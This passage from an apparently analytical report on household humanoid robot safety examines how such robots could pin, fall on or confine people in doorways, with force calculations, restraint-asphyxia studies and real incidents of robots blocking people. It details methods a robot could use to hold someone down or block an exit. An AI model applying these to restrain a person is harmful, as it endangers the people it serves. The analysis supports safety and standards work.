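Almost anyone in the strength table could push aside an arm that yields at 15 N. However, the limit is a learned behaviour and doesn't change the robot's hardware. The researchers made it adjustable because helping someone stand up takes a firmer arm than hugging. Whoever controls the setting can therefore make it easier or harder for a person to get free.

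### Humanoids that embrace and pull loads

Other research trains the same robot to resist force. In *HULK*, Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026) argue that an arm that yields to unexpected contact is poorly suited to carrying a heavy load. They trained one controller to withstand forces of up to 40 N sideways and 50 N downward at each wrist. They trained another on 130,000 computer-generated grasps to walk while holding large objects against the body, then combined the two. The first controller also withstood pushes of up to 130 N on the torso, well above the 78 N an average man can exert with one hand while standing unbraced.

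*Embracing Bulky Objects with Humanoid Robots* (2025) and *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026) also describe robots that hold objects with more than their hands. Spreading the contact over the arms and torso lets a robot carry things too large or heavy for its fingers. It would also let a robot hold a person with a low force at each point. The comparison is limited because a person, unlike a box, can change shape and look for the weakest part of the hold.

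The pulling experiments give more direct figures. *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) had a G1 push a cart with a commanded force that rose to 40 N and pull it with 35 N. *Ctrl-F* (2026) tested force commands of 10, 20 and 30 N. The table lists these with the other G1 forces.

| Test | Force | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
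| Pull with both hands, stepping backward | 167.7 N | Average peak | Li and colleagues |
| Pull with both hands, walking forward | 145.5 N | Average peak | Li and colleagues |
| Open a fire door with one hand | about 60 N | Pull required | Li and colleagues |
| Push aside the stiffest arm | 51.1 N | Peak on a force gauge | Lu and colleagues |
| Push a cart | up to 40 N | Command | *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* |
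| Hold a set force | 10–30 N | Command | *Ctrl-F* |
| Push aside the yielding arm | 5–15 N | Adjustable limit | Lu and colleagues |

Much of the spread comes from software. Li and colleagues compared five controllers on the same backward pull, with the same robot and posture. The weakest reached 55 N and the strongest 168 N. An update could therefore triple how hard a household robot pulls without any change to its motors, which is a problem for a promise that Musk placed "at a mechanical level". Friction and body weight still limit the pull, but a robot that is well below that limit today may later pull harder.

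Some controllers also respond to resistance by pushing harder. In *Ctrl-F*, a G1 drags a cart with locked wheels across a carpet while a high-level planner adjusts the force. When the load increased partway through a task, the robot kept its pace with the planner but slowed down with a fixed force command. If such a robot were leading a man by the hand and he pulled back, it might pull harder, as it would with a heavier load, unless its developers had trained it to distinguish the two.

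A robot can move a heavy load on wheels with very little force. *Humanoid Rickshaw Pulling* (2026) reports that a G1 pulled a rickshaw and passenger with a combined mass of 115 kg at 2.6 m/s. If rolling resistance is 1.5 percent of the weight, keeping them moving on level ground takes only about 17 N, which is too little to drag the same passenger across a carpet.

A weak robot can, however, control where a person goes if that person is on wheels. In Li and colleagues' tests, a remote-controlled G1 successfully pushed a wheelchair with a 60 kg load in 19 of 20 attempts. If someone who cannot walk is sitting in the chair, the robot can hold them back by the chair's handles without touching them, so no contact limit applies. A woman whose chair starts to roll at 13 N would need about 185 N at the wheel rims to drag a 35 kg robot behind her.

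## Pinning a person with the robot's own weight

A robot lying on a person presses down with its weight, which a limit on motor force does not reduce. A 30 kg robot such as NEO weighs 294 N whether it is running, switched off or broken. The standard permits 140 N on a man's chest, the weight of about 14 kg, so NEO's full weight resting there would be about twice the limit. A 57 kg robot, such as the one Tesla planned in 2021, would press with up to 559 N, four times the limit.

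The load is lower if part of the robot rests on the floor. Suppose a stiff 30 kg robot topples forward and its upper body lands on the person while its feet stay on the floor. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m from its feet and it touches the person's chest 1.2 m from its feet, the chest carries 294 × 0.9 / 1.2 = 220 N. The same calculation gives 419 N for the 57 kg robot.

The 30 kg robot, if it touched only his chest, would have to carry at least 154 N on its own arms and legs to stay within the limit, for example by kneeling over him. If its battery ran out, backdrivable joints would fold and let the rest of its weight fall on him, whereas braked joints would keep it propped up.

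The release switch that DGUV suggests for trapped workers would not free someone pinned under a robot's weight, because releasing the brakes makes the robot limp but does not reduce its weight.

### Spreading the weight over the body

A robot can rest its full weight on a person and still meet every limit in the table, provided the weight is spread over enough of the person's body. If the 57 kg robot lies lengthwise on a man who is on his back, it might put 130 N on his chest, 170 N on his pelvis and 259 N on his two thighs together. Each contact is then below its limit, but he still has 559 N on top of him.

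A stiff robot would rarely spread its weight so neatly, because it rests on whatever sticks up furthest. When he inhales, his chest rises and takes a larger share of the load, so he lifts part of the robot with every breath. A test device that doesn't breathe would not register this change.

### Getting out from under a robot

Lifting the robot clear takes a push equal to its weight. In the strength surveys, the average woman pushed upward with 135 N and the average man with 232 N, so neither could lift 294 N with their arms. The strong man, who pushed with 299 N, could barely do so, and nobody in the strength table could lift 559 N this way.

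Tipping the robot off takes less force than lifting it. Raising one end of a stiff, evenly built robot takes about half its weight, or 147 N for the 30 kg robot. The average man can do that if his arms are free, but the average woman falls 12 N short. Tipping the 57 kg robot takes 280 N, which only the strong man can manage.

Wrestlers escape from under an opponent by *bridging*, which means planting the feet close to the hips and driving the hips upward. If the 30 kg robot rests on a woman's pelvis, 50 cm from her shoulders, and her feet are 90 cm from her shoulders, her feet have to push down with an extra 294 × 50 / 90 = 163 N. Healthy legs can easily do that, and once her hips are up she can turn them to one side and let the robot slide off. Bridging works poorly if the robot lies across her upper chest, because her shoulders stay on the floor, and it fails if the robot's weight on her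 thighs keeps her from drawing up her feet.

She can also roll over. If her trunk is 35 cm wide and the robot's weight acts on its midline, the robot adds 294 × 0.175 = 51 newton-metres, about the edge of her trunk, to the torque she needs to roll her own body. If she first shifts the robot 10 cm towards the side she is rolling to, the extra torque drops to 22 newton-metres.

Sliding out is harder. A robot lying entirely on top of a 60 kg woman moves with her, so she can slide out only if something, such as a sofa leg, holds it back. With a friction coefficient of 0.3 above and below her, she would then need 0.3 × 294 + 0.3 × (589 + 294) = 353 N to move her whole body at once, but the average woman in the surveys pulled horizontally with 245 N. She would do better to move one shoulder or hip at a time.

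All these escapes work best against a robot that doesn't react. Even then, a limp robot, unlike a stiff one, sags into the gaps around her body, and raising one end leaves the rest in place. But she can move it off her one part at a time, since a limp arm with 6 percent of the robot's mass weighs only about 18 N.

A robot that moves to follow her is much harder to escape. Each time she shifts its weight 10 cm to one side, it can shift back and restore the 51 newton-metres she has to overcome. This takes little force, because its weight already presses her down and it only has to keep its centre of mass above hers. A limit on how hard its arms may push would hardly prevent this. The controller could also use the same ability to free her by rolling the robot off.

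### Breathing under a weight

The most relevant experiments come from research on police restraint. In *Ventilatory and Metabolic Demands During Aggressive Physical Restraint in Healthy Adults*, Michalewicz, Chan and colleagues (2007) tested 15 men and 15 women, all healthy, with an average age in the twenties. They measured how much air each volunteer could move in and out per minute when breathing as hard as possible while sitting, lying face down with wrists and ankles tied together behind the back, and lying face down untied with weights spread evenly over the back. Volunteers under 68 kg had lighter weights placed on them.

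| Position | Weight on the back | Average (litres per minute) | Lowest volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seated | None | 156 | 75 |
| Face down, tied | None | 128 | 65 |
| Face down | 22.7 or 34.1 kg | 137 | 85 |
| Face down | 56.8 or 68.2 kg | 122 | 61 |
| Face down | 90.2 or 102.3 kg | 109 | 57 |

NEO's mass falls between the two weights in the lightest pair, and the lower weight in the middle pair almost equals Tesla's target of 57 kg. The volunteers kept 88 percent of their seated capacity under the lightest pair and 78 percent under the middle pair. They still kept 70 percent under the heaviest load, which for the larger volunteers was about 1,000 N, nearly five times the 210 N that the standard permits on the back.

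In a second test, 27 volunteers struggled as hard as they could for a minute while tied up, with no weight on them. They used less than half of the breathing capacity they had in that position. Michalewicz and colleagues concluded that neither the weights nor the struggle had restricted breathing to a clinically important degree. However, they did not test the two together, and a weight spread evenly over the back is gentler than a knee or a robot's elbow.

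In *Thoracic weighting of restrained subjects during exhaustion recovery*, Campbell, Dakin and colleagues (2021) placed sand weighing 35 percent of each volunteer's body weight on his upper back for five minutes, once before and once after a few minutes of hard cycling. The sand averaged about 28 kg for the 17 healthy men in the analysis, close to the mass of NEO. Electrodes around the chest tracked how much air stayed in the lungs after each breath out.

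After the exercise, this reserve dropped in all groups. It then held steady in men whose arms lay at their sides, but kept shrinking by 13 to 14 percent of a normal breath each minute in men who held their hands behind their back or head. Campbell and colleagues took this as a sign that breathing was getting harder, although they did not measure the effort. The men found the procedure uncomfortable but tolerable. A weight lower on the back, where the ribs flex more, might have had a stronger effect.

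These volunteers lay face down. *Safety and applicability of a pre-stage public access ventilator for trained laypersons*, a test of an emergency ventilator, provides a little evidence about people lying on their backs. To imitate lungs that are hard to inflate, the researchers laid 14 kg of wrist weights on the chests of healthy volunteers, which is almost exactly the load the standard permits on the chest for as long as contact lasts.

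### How much weight kills

A heavy enough load kills by breaking the ribs. In *Acute forces required for fatal compression asphyxia*, Kroll, Still and colleagues (2017) modelled the chest of an adult man as a stack of bony rings joined by the breastbone. They calculated that it takes about 2,550 N of steady load, or 4,050 N of rapid load, to break three neighbouring ribs on both sides, which leaves the chest wall too loose to draw in air. The steady load is nearly nine times the weight of the 30 kg robot and more than four times that of the 57 kg robot.

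Kroll and colleagues checked the model against records from English courts, which once piled weights on defendants who refused to plead. Several men survived about 170 to 180 kg and could still talk. John Weekes of Horsham died when the executioner lay down on top of the 350 lb (159 kg) already on him. Nathaniel Hawes agreed to plead after seven minutes under 250 lb (113 kg), but his chest hurt until his death soon afterward, and Kroll and colleagues suspect he had broken ribs.

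The model covers only loads lasting less than four minutes, and it does not cover women, children or people with weak bones. People can also suffocate with their ribs intact. Gill and Landi (2004) reviewed the deaths of nine people in a crowd at a New York basketball game in 1991. All nine died from compression of the chest, and none had a fracture.

The UBC Wiki page on crowd crushes repeats an estimate that a force of 1,112 N can kill by slow suffocation in four to six minutes. Hawes survived that force, the weight of 250 lb, for seven minutes, so it cannot be a sharp threshold. It is about twice the weight of the 57 kg robot. A healthy man would therefore probably survive several minutes under any of the humanoids compared earlier, the heaviest of which is the 61 kg Figure 03.

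### The dispute over laboratory results

Experts disagree about how much can be learned about real restraint from the volunteer experiments. Mark Kroll, who led the fatal-compression study, called the danger of holding people face down a "stubborn myth" in a Force Science News article. He and two of his co-authors have served as experts in lawsuits over police force. One of those two, Tom Neuman, also worked on the 2007 experiment with weights.

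*Incidents of sudden death during restraint of agitated individuals in Sweden* (Tyr, Lindeman and colleagues, 2025) reports 52 such deaths between 1992 and 2024. In 47 of them the person was face down, and in 29 someone had pressed on the person's back, but in 17 the records mention no pressure. Police were involved in most cases, but nursing staff carried out four of the restraints alone and two together with police.

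Blood samples from 15 of the dead were extremely acidic, with an average pH of 6.52 against a normal value of about 7.4. Tyr and colleagues propose that a frantic struggle first made the blood acidic, which the body can offset only by breathing 80 to 100 litres of air per minute to get rid of carbon dioxide. They think restraint then prevented such fast breathing, so the acidity rose further and the heart stopped.

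They also explain that volunteers would not show this because the exercise in the laboratory studies was moderate, which typically keeps lactate, a marker of this acid build-up, below about 4 millimoles per litre of blood. The median in the people who died was 30. No ethics committee would let researchers exhaust volunteers to that degree and then restrain them.

The figures from the 2007 experiment fit this explanation better than the experiment's conclusion suggests. With the middle weights on their backs, the volunteers could breathe 122 litres of air per minute on average, enough for the fast breathing that Tyr and colleagues describe. But at least one volunteer could breathe only 61 litres per minute, and a person can keep up maximal breathing only briefly.

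The Swedish series contains only deaths, so it cannot be used to estimate how often people survive the same treatment. Tyr and colleagues think that holding someone face down is not lethal in itself, and that the dangerous exhaustion occurs almost only in people with severe delirium.

The philosophers of science Fischer and Jukola (2026) argue in *Studying asphyxiation in the lab* that it takes less evidence to show that a restraint position can cause suffocation than to show that it cannot. One set of conditions that causes suffocation is enough to prove the first claim, but proving the second would require researchers to rule out suffocation at every realistic weight and in every state of health. Experiments on healthy people with safe weights can establish the first claim but not the second. In their view, some researchers engaged in "false advertising" by presenting such experiments as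 evidence that restraint is harmless.

Their argument is persuasive, and existing results support it. A study of people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways, found that some showed no measurable effects from lying tied up face down, while others got worse. The weight experiments show that a calm, healthy young adult can breathe under a load as heavy as a household humanoid, at least for a few minutes, but they don't justify assuming the same of a frightened person who has fought the robot for five minutes, or of anyone with bad lungs.

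### Humanoids that fall on people

A robot is more likely to fall on someone by accident than by design. A walking robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance, so a power failure or a faulty joint can bring it down. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types of accident. "Fall onto human" is the most common, with 18 events, or 14 percent. These counts don't give a rate per hour of use, and the classification has no separate category for people who stayed pinned.

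When a robot falls on a person, the impact can do more harm than the weight that then rests on them. If the centre of mass of a 30 kg robot drops 60 cm onto a person lying on the floor, the fall releases about 177 joules, and a 57 kg robot would release about 335 joules. Kroll and colleagues calculated that breaking six ribs with a rapid load takes about 202 joules. The floor and the robot's joints would normally absorb some of the energy, but the fall could still cause serious injury.

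A robot that falls on a person also exceeds the contact limits. The limit for brief contact with the chest is 280 N, which is less than the 30 kg robot's weight of 294 N, so a force within the limit could not slow the robot's fall. DGUV requires that contact with a robot not knock over a standing worker, but it wrote that rule for factory robots.

Developers have mostly worked on protecting the robot when it falls. Starting from the premise that falls are inevitable, *SafeFall* (2025) describes a controller that predicts them and makes a Unitree G1 land in a way that protects its fragile parts. The controller uses only measurements of the robot's own joints and movement, so it cannot detect a child lying where the robot is about to land.

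Padding might help both the robot and the person under it. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that a humanoid called PM01 survived more than thirty falls in a row with soft protectors on its body. The protectors reduced the area of its surface exposed to pressures above 10 megapascals from 675 to 143 cm². But 10 megapascals is 1,000 N/cm², several times what the standard permits anywhere on the human body. The robot fell on the ground, and a human body would yield more, so pressures on a person would be lower. The person would still bear the robot's full weight and the added weight of the padding.

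The PM01 also got up again after its falls. To get up, a robot has to push down on something. If one of its hands is on the stomach of a person underneath it, much of its weight may pass through that hand for a moment.

In *Beyond human imitation*, Universal Robots' technology chief David Brandt assesses how reliable a humanoid's balance should be. Factory safety engineers grade the reliability of safety functions from a (lowest) to e (highest). Brandt argues that a falling robot of 30 kg or more can injure people, who often cannot get out of the way, for example when it falls from behind. He calls for at least grade c where everyone wears protective shoes and there are no children or stairs, and grade e elsewhere, which would include most homes. His company sells competing robot arms, but his reasoning follows the usual method for such assessments. He adds that few humanoids, if any, come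 with credible claims about stability.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (August 2026) examines what happens when someone presses stop. Even if the equipment that sends the stop signal consists entirely of certified parts, the robot depends on its maker's own balancing software to come to a standstill without falling, and nobody has established a failure rate for that software. The paper finds no standard that governs this risk. In the meantime, it recommends that operators keep walking speeds low enough for the robot to recover its balance and treat a balancing fault as a fall hazard that needs physical protection.

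According to Brandt, ISO is still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that balance actively. It would apply to factories, so it might not cover household robots, which the contact limits already don't cover.

### Who is in real danger

The same load is more dangerous to a smaller person. The sand in the 2021 experiment equalled 35 percent of each man's body weight. A 30 kg robot equals 67 percent of a 45 kg woman's weight and two and a half times a 12 kg toddler's. Adults have suffocated small children by rolling onto them in bed, and even the lightest of these humanoids is heavy enough to do the same.

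Ribs weaken with age. Kroll and colleagues cite evidence that they lose about 22 percent of their strength between the ages of 20 and 50, and osteoporosis weakens bones further. They also report that rescuers press on the chest with about 644 N during resuscitation and break ribs in 8 to 31 percent of cases, mostly in older patients. The 57 kg robot weighs about 560 N, which is not far below that force.

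Illness can make a moderate load dangerous. *Physical restraint within the prehospital Emergency Medical Care Environment*, a review of restraint by ambulance crews, lists obese men, people with psychosis, users of stimulant drugs and people with underlying medical conditions as those most likely to suffer cardiac arrest. A typical warning sign, it reports, is that a patient who has been fighting the restraint suddenly goes limp. A robot programmed to treat the end of a struggle as consent or calm would respond wrongly to this sign.

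Someone who has already fallen may find it hardest to get out from under a robot. If a 30 kg robot stumbles while helping an older woman up from her kitchen floor, it could land across her legs, and she would have no strength to spare for bridging or rolling out from under it. A visitor could drag the robot off her in seconds, but if she lives alone, the robot may be her only means of calling for help.

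## Standing in a doorway as an obstacle

A robot can keep someone in a room without touching them. If it stands still in the only doorway, it exerts no force and so meets every contact limit. Whether the person can leave depends on how much of the doorway the robot fills and how hard it is to move.

### Cages

Roboticists call this kind of confinement *caging*. A cage holds an object without gripping it by blocking every way out, as an upturned glass holds a spider. *Free Space of Rigid Objects* (2020) traces the idea to Kuperberg, who in 1990 described placing points around a polygon so that it could not move arbitrarily far away. *Physics-Informed Eikonal Caging for Whole-Arm Manipulation Planning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition, in which the surroundings cage an object if it cannot leave a bounded region without passing through something solid.

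A robot can use existing walls as part of a cage. *A Convex-Combinatorial Model for Planar Caging* (2018) gives the example of trapping an object against a wall. In a room with a single exit, the walls already block every other way out, so the robot only has to fill a gap of about 80 cm.

Whether a cage holds also depends on the shape of what is inside it. A person on foot can turn sideways, crouch or climb, so they may get out through a gap that would stop a box as wide as their shoulders. A wheelchair user can't do any of this without leaving the chair.

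A *partial cage* leaves a narrow way out. Zhang and colleagues measure how well a robot encloses an object by the shortest time the object would need to escape at a limited speed. For a complete cage, that time is infinite. The measure suits a doorway because taking thirty seconds to edge past a robot is usually a nuisance but could be fatal in a fire.

An object in an *energy-bounded cage* can escape only if something supplies enough energy, for example to lift it against gravity. *CageCoOpt* (2024) calls the least energy needed the minimum escape energy, and *Characterizing Manipulation Robustness through Energy Margin and Caging Analysis* (2024) cites versions that count work against friction.

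Escape force is a more useful measure than energy of whether a person can get out of a room when a robot is blocking the doorway. Consider a 60 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor and 12 cm in front of its heels. Tipping it over backwards takes about 5 joules, as much as lifting a 1.5-litre bottle of water by 30 cm. Sliding it 60 cm across a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 takes 212 joules, about as much as a 60 kg woman needs to climb two stairs. Almost anyone can supply that much energy, but not everyone can push hard enough to get the robot moving.

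### How much of the doorway a robot fills

Interior doors in homes are typically 70 to 90 cm wide. A humanoid 50 cm wide and 30 cm deep with its arms at its sides would leave 15 cm on each side if it stood in the middle of an 80 cm doorway, facing the room. A small child might fit through that gap. If the robot stood against one side of the frame, the gap would be 30 cm. An adult who measures 25 cm from chest to back could edge through sideways, but a heavily built man or a woman in late pregnancy probably could not. If the robot also turned side-on, the gap would grow to 50 cm.

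A wheelchair 65 cm wide can't fit through any of these gaps. American accessibility rules require public doorways to have a clear width of at least 32 inches (about 81 cm), which is little more than the chair and the user's hands take up. A wheelchair user therefore needs the robot to move out of the doorway completely.

If the door opens into the room, the robot can block it from inside the room by standing where the door would swing, so that the person has to pull the door against it. The door gives her some leverage. If the handle is 75 cm from the hinges and the robot stands 40 cm from them, a pull of 188 N at the handle will move a robot that slides at 353 N. That is still far more than the 108 N that young men managed when pulling with their feet side by side.

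### Moving a robot that stands still

A 60 kg robot weighs 589 N, so a push of about 353 N slides it on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6. Like a robot that someone drags by the arm, it usually topples before it slides. The formula for the limit on a standing person's pull on a handle, *F* = *W* × *d* / *h*, also gives the push that topples the robot, with *d* now the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the far edge of its feet or wheels. The table assumes a *d* of 0.12 m for a stiff humanoid with its feet side by side, 0.3 m for one that leans into the push with a foot behind it, and 0.25 m for a robot on a wheeled base with locked wheels. It compares the resulting forces with the pushes of the four people in the strength table.

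| Robot (60 kg) | Force needed | Who can do it with one hand, unbraced | Who can do it with both hands, feet braced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff humanoid, pushed at 1.2 m | 59 N (topples) | Average and strong man | All four |
| Humanoid with a foot behind it, pushed at 1.2 m | 147 N (topples) | Nobody | All but the weak woman |
| Wheeled base, pushed at 0.9 m | 163 N (topples) | Nobody | All but the weak woman |
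| Any of these, pushed near the floor | 353 N (slides) | Nobody | Average and strong man |

The last row probably overstates what the two men can do, because pushing near the floor is awkward. It also applies only to very low pushes. The stiff humanoid slides instead of toppling only if pushed less than 20 cm above the floor. The limit is 42 cm for the wheeled base and 50 cm for the humanoid with a foot behind it.

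A person without a footrest can brace by leaning forward. If a 60 kg woman sets one foot back so that her centre of mass is 45 cm in front of it, her weight can support a push of 221 N at a height of 1.2 m. Her arms are probably strong enough, since women braced against a footrest pushed with 234 N on average. Most healthy adults could therefore topple any of these robots if they set their feet first.

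People who push lower down have less leverage on the robot. A wheelchair user who pushes the stiff humanoid at 0.9 m needs 79 N to move it instead of 59 N, and her chair rolls backwards at about 13 N unless she sets the brakes. A toddler pushing at 0.6 m needs 118 N, but a 12 kg toddler in rubber-soled shoes slides at 71 N and so cannot move the robot.

The contact limits don't help any of them, even if the robot gives way whenever a contact reaches its limit. The standard permits 140 N of lasting force on each hand. When the woman pushes with 147 N, each palm carries about 74 N, so the robot never has to yield.

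### Robots that resist a shove

A humanoid with working balance control is harder to topple because it can lean or step. Researchers usually test this with a short push and measure the push's *impulse*, which is its force multiplied by its duration.

*RecoverFormer* (2026) describes pushing a simulated 35 kg Unitree G1 on the torso from eight directions. In *HAFO*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) also simulated a G1 and pushed it sideways and lengthwise. *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports the largest pushes from which a humanoid recovered while walking at 0.1 m/s.

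| Source | Push | Impulse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RecoverFormer* | 100 N for 0.1 s | 10 N·s | Always recovered |
| *RecoverFormer* | 300 N for 0.1 s | 30 N·s | Recovered in more than 68% of trials |
| *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* | 205 N backward for 0.12 s | 25 N·s | Largest recoverable push |
| *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* | 245 N forward for 0.12 s | 29 N·s | Largest recoverable push |
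| Dong and colleagues | 250 N for 0.2 s | 50 N·s | Recovered |

*ADP* (2026) uses a much harsher test, an impulse of 99 N·s that changes the robot's speed by 3 m/s. Its controller recovered in about half the time taken by one trained with an established method.

If a 60 kg woman walks into a 35 kg robot at 1 m/s and the two move off together, the robot receives an impulse of about 22 N·s. Most of the robots in the table would probably stay upright.

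A robot that stays upright when pushed can still be moved out of the doorway. According to *RecoverFormer*, the robot adjusted its posture on the spot after weak pushes but took several steps after strong ones. A door frame is about 15 cm deep, so one or two steps backwards would take the robot out of it. The woman might then get past, unless the robot returns to the doorway or the passage beyond is too narrow.

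A standing robot is less able to resist a steady push than you would expect from these figures. In the rope tests by Li and colleagues, the real G1 stood in place and pulled forwards with only 35 N using both hands, and with 58 N using one. The rope pulled the robot backwards, much as a person would push it backwards out of a doorway. When the robot walked forwards against the rope, it reached 145 N.

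If these forces grow in proportion to weight, a 60 kg robot would reach about 61, 100 and 249 N. The lowest value is close to the 59 N calculated for the stiff humanoid. The highest is slightly above the average woman's push with braced feet, so a robot that walks into her push might hold its ground or push her back. It would then be pressing on her, so the contact limits would apply again.

Developers can also train a humanoid to yield when someone pulls on it. *CompliantBot* (2026) describes a robot that raises its arm when someone pulls gently on its wrist during a walk, and also steps sideways when the pull is stronger. A frail person might be able to lead such a robot out of a doorway by the hand.

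### Wedged against the frame

A door frame can brace a robot against a push as well as a pull. Suppose the stiff 60 kg humanoid stands in the opening and presses outwards on both sides of the frame with 80 N per hand, which corresponds to the payload of one of NEO's arms. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 between hands and frame, this adds 80 N of resistance. If the hands are at the height of the push, the force needed to topple the robot rises from 59 to 139 N, slightly more than the strong man exerted with one unbraced hand.

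The robot can resist a much harder push if it stands just inside the room with its back to the doorway and spreads its arms across the wall on both sides. Anyone who pushes it towards the doorway then presses its arms against the wall, which carries the load. If its shoulder joints are 40 cm apart, the edges of an 80 cm opening touch its arms only 20 cm from those joints, so a push of 353 N would load each shoulder with about 35 newton-metres. The arms don't have to be strong to withstand this, since an arm that can hold 8 kg 60 cm from the shoulder produces 47 newton-metres.

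The frame braces the robot against a push but not against a pull into the room, so the person should pull. If the robot's centre of mass is also 12 cm behind its toes, a pull of 59 N at a height of 1.2 m topples it. The average woman can pull with 66 N using one arm and no brace, but the weak woman manages only 27 N. The toppled robot falls towards the person pulling it.

Controllers that use walls for support already exist. In *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (2026), a humanoid caught itself with its hands after people pushed it. When it stood with a wall in front and a tilted surface beside it, better planning of the hand contacts cut its average recovery time by 57 percent. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) reports that a simulated Unitree H1-2 braced itself with its hands when pushed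 with 300 N or more.

Bracing against its surroundings also helps a robot sustain a steady force. In the *Brace Yourself* experiments, a braced robot could press with up to 60 N at the centre and upper test positions, while the unbraced robot never sustained more than 13.5 N for a full second. A door frame offers the same kind of support within easy reach on both sides.

### After the robot falls

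Toppling the robot may not clear the way out. A 60 kg humanoid that falls in the doorway leaves an obstacle 20 or 30 cm high. A fit adult can step over it, but someone with a walking frame would have to lift the frame across and keep their balance on one leg, and a wheelchair cannot cross it.

The wheelchair user could try to drag the robot aside. On the same floor this takes up to 353 N, more than three times what the average woman can pull with one arm from a fixed seat, and she would have to bend down to reach it. She might find it easier to move one end at a time. She may also have lost her easiest way out, which was for someone to tell the robot to step aside, because it can't do that once it has fallen and broken.

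A door that opens into the room makes this worse. If the stiff humanoid stands in the door's path and the door touches it at 1.2 m, a pull of about 31 N at the handle knocks it over. The robot may then lie in the door's path, and the person has to slide it out of the way. This takes around 188 N at the handle if the robot lies as far from the hinges as it stood, and more if it catches on a bath or a bed.

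An undamaged robot may also get up again. In simulation, the H1-2 returned to standing in 93.4 percent of 10,000 trials, starting from positions that included kneeling, sitting and lying on its back. It took five seconds on average. A healthy adult can be well down the corridor in that time, but an older man with a stick might still have one foot on each side of the robot when it starts to rise.

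### Machines that have blocked people

The best-documented case of a robot blocking a person happened outdoors. On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street. A Starship delivery robot was standing on the kerb ramp on the far side. In her account, published by the NCDJ, Ackerman writes that the robot did not move as the walk signal ended, and that she was still in the road when the traffic light turned green.

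She escaped by driving up the kerb beside the ramp. Girma (2020) quotes her explanation that this causes a painful jolt and can leave the chair stuck halfway up. In caging research terms, the robot and the kerb formed a partial cage. A pedestrian without a wheelchair would hardly have noticed it, since the robot was only about two feet (60 cm) tall and anyone who could climb a kerb could walk around it.

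The university paused its tests of the robots the same day, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). The Spoon reported that another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said one of the robots had blocked her on a pavement earlier that month. Testing resumed before the end of October, according to a newspaper article that Currier (2019) reposted. Girma, who uses a guide dog, later met a delivery robot and hoped it would detect her and roll away, but it stayed where it was.

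Nobody reported that these robots had struck or pressed on anyone, so a limit on contact force would not have changed what happened. Ackerman's problem was that she had only a few seconds before the traffic moved.

Robotaxis have confined people by stopping in traffic with passengers inside. More than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped one evening in Wuhan, China, because of what police called a system malfunction. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes one passenger who read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that help was on its way, and finally opened the door and got out.

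Other passengers in Wuhan stayed in their taxis because they were afraid to get out. The taxis had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. Opening the door took very little force, but an escape force describes only the obstacle, not the danger beyond it. A robot in a doorway at the top of a steep staircase might confine someone in the same way, because a person who pushed it over might fall down the stairs with it.

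Stopped vehicles can also keep helpers out. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, more than 60 Waymo cars stopped and people had to clear them away, including some that were blocking emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief near Phoenix, wants robotaxi companies to agree on standard procedures so that crews don't have to guess how to immobilise a car, open its doors or reach its remote staff. A paramedic who finds a humanoid standing in a patient's bedroom doorway would face similar questions.

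### Whether people push past a robot

Someone strong enough to move a robot may still not try, perhaps because it belongs to someone else and costs $20,000, or because it looks about to move. Experiments suggest that people often give way to robots, though much depends on what the robot does.

In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2016), volunteers walked towards a goal while a mobile robot crossed their path. They tended to let the robot go first, even when they would probably have passed ahead of it. They behaved differently when the other party was a person. Uncertainty may be part of the reason. In *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out that not knowing how robots behave causes pedestrians discomfort and confusion. They designed signals that a robot at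 a doorway can use to show it is letting a person through.

People are less happy to give way to a robot when they think it should wait. In an online study, Babel et al. (2024) showed 335 participants a humanoid delivery robot at a lift too small for both the robot and the participant. The robot asked or ordered the participant to let it go first, then either entered or waited for the next ride. According to a summary by the British innovation charity Nesta, most people expected robots to wait and were less accepting of one that pushed ahead. However, the encounter went more smoothly when participants expected an assertive robot and it asked politely. A household robot that says "please stay inside for now" in a friendly voice might therefore meet less resistance than one that silently blocks the way.

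Robots can also pressure people to continue something they want to stop. *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* describes an experiment in which a robot acting as an authority figure got people to continue a very tedious task. But a robot's presence alone may have no effect. When researchers left a robot to guard some food, people took as much as they did without it, according to ZME Science. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz, commenting on the result, said this was because the robot didn't speak to people or visibly watch them, so they were unlikely to expect it to object or report them.

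A robot that speaks at a doorway has more influence. On two Sundays, a wheeled robot with two arms stood in front of a building's exit, between visitors and the button that opened the door, and told them to use another exit 30 metres away. Of 37 people, 29 obeyed. When the robot also made itself taller and opened its arms at anyone who kept approaching, 29 of 48 obeyed. The threatening movements did not make people more compliant and may have provoked some.

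Those who disobeyed had enough room to walk around the robot without moving it, and those who obeyed only had to take a short walk. The result may therefore not apply to someone whose only way out is behind the robot. That person has a much stronger reason to push it, but may also decide, like some of the passengers in Wuhan, that it is safer to wait for help.

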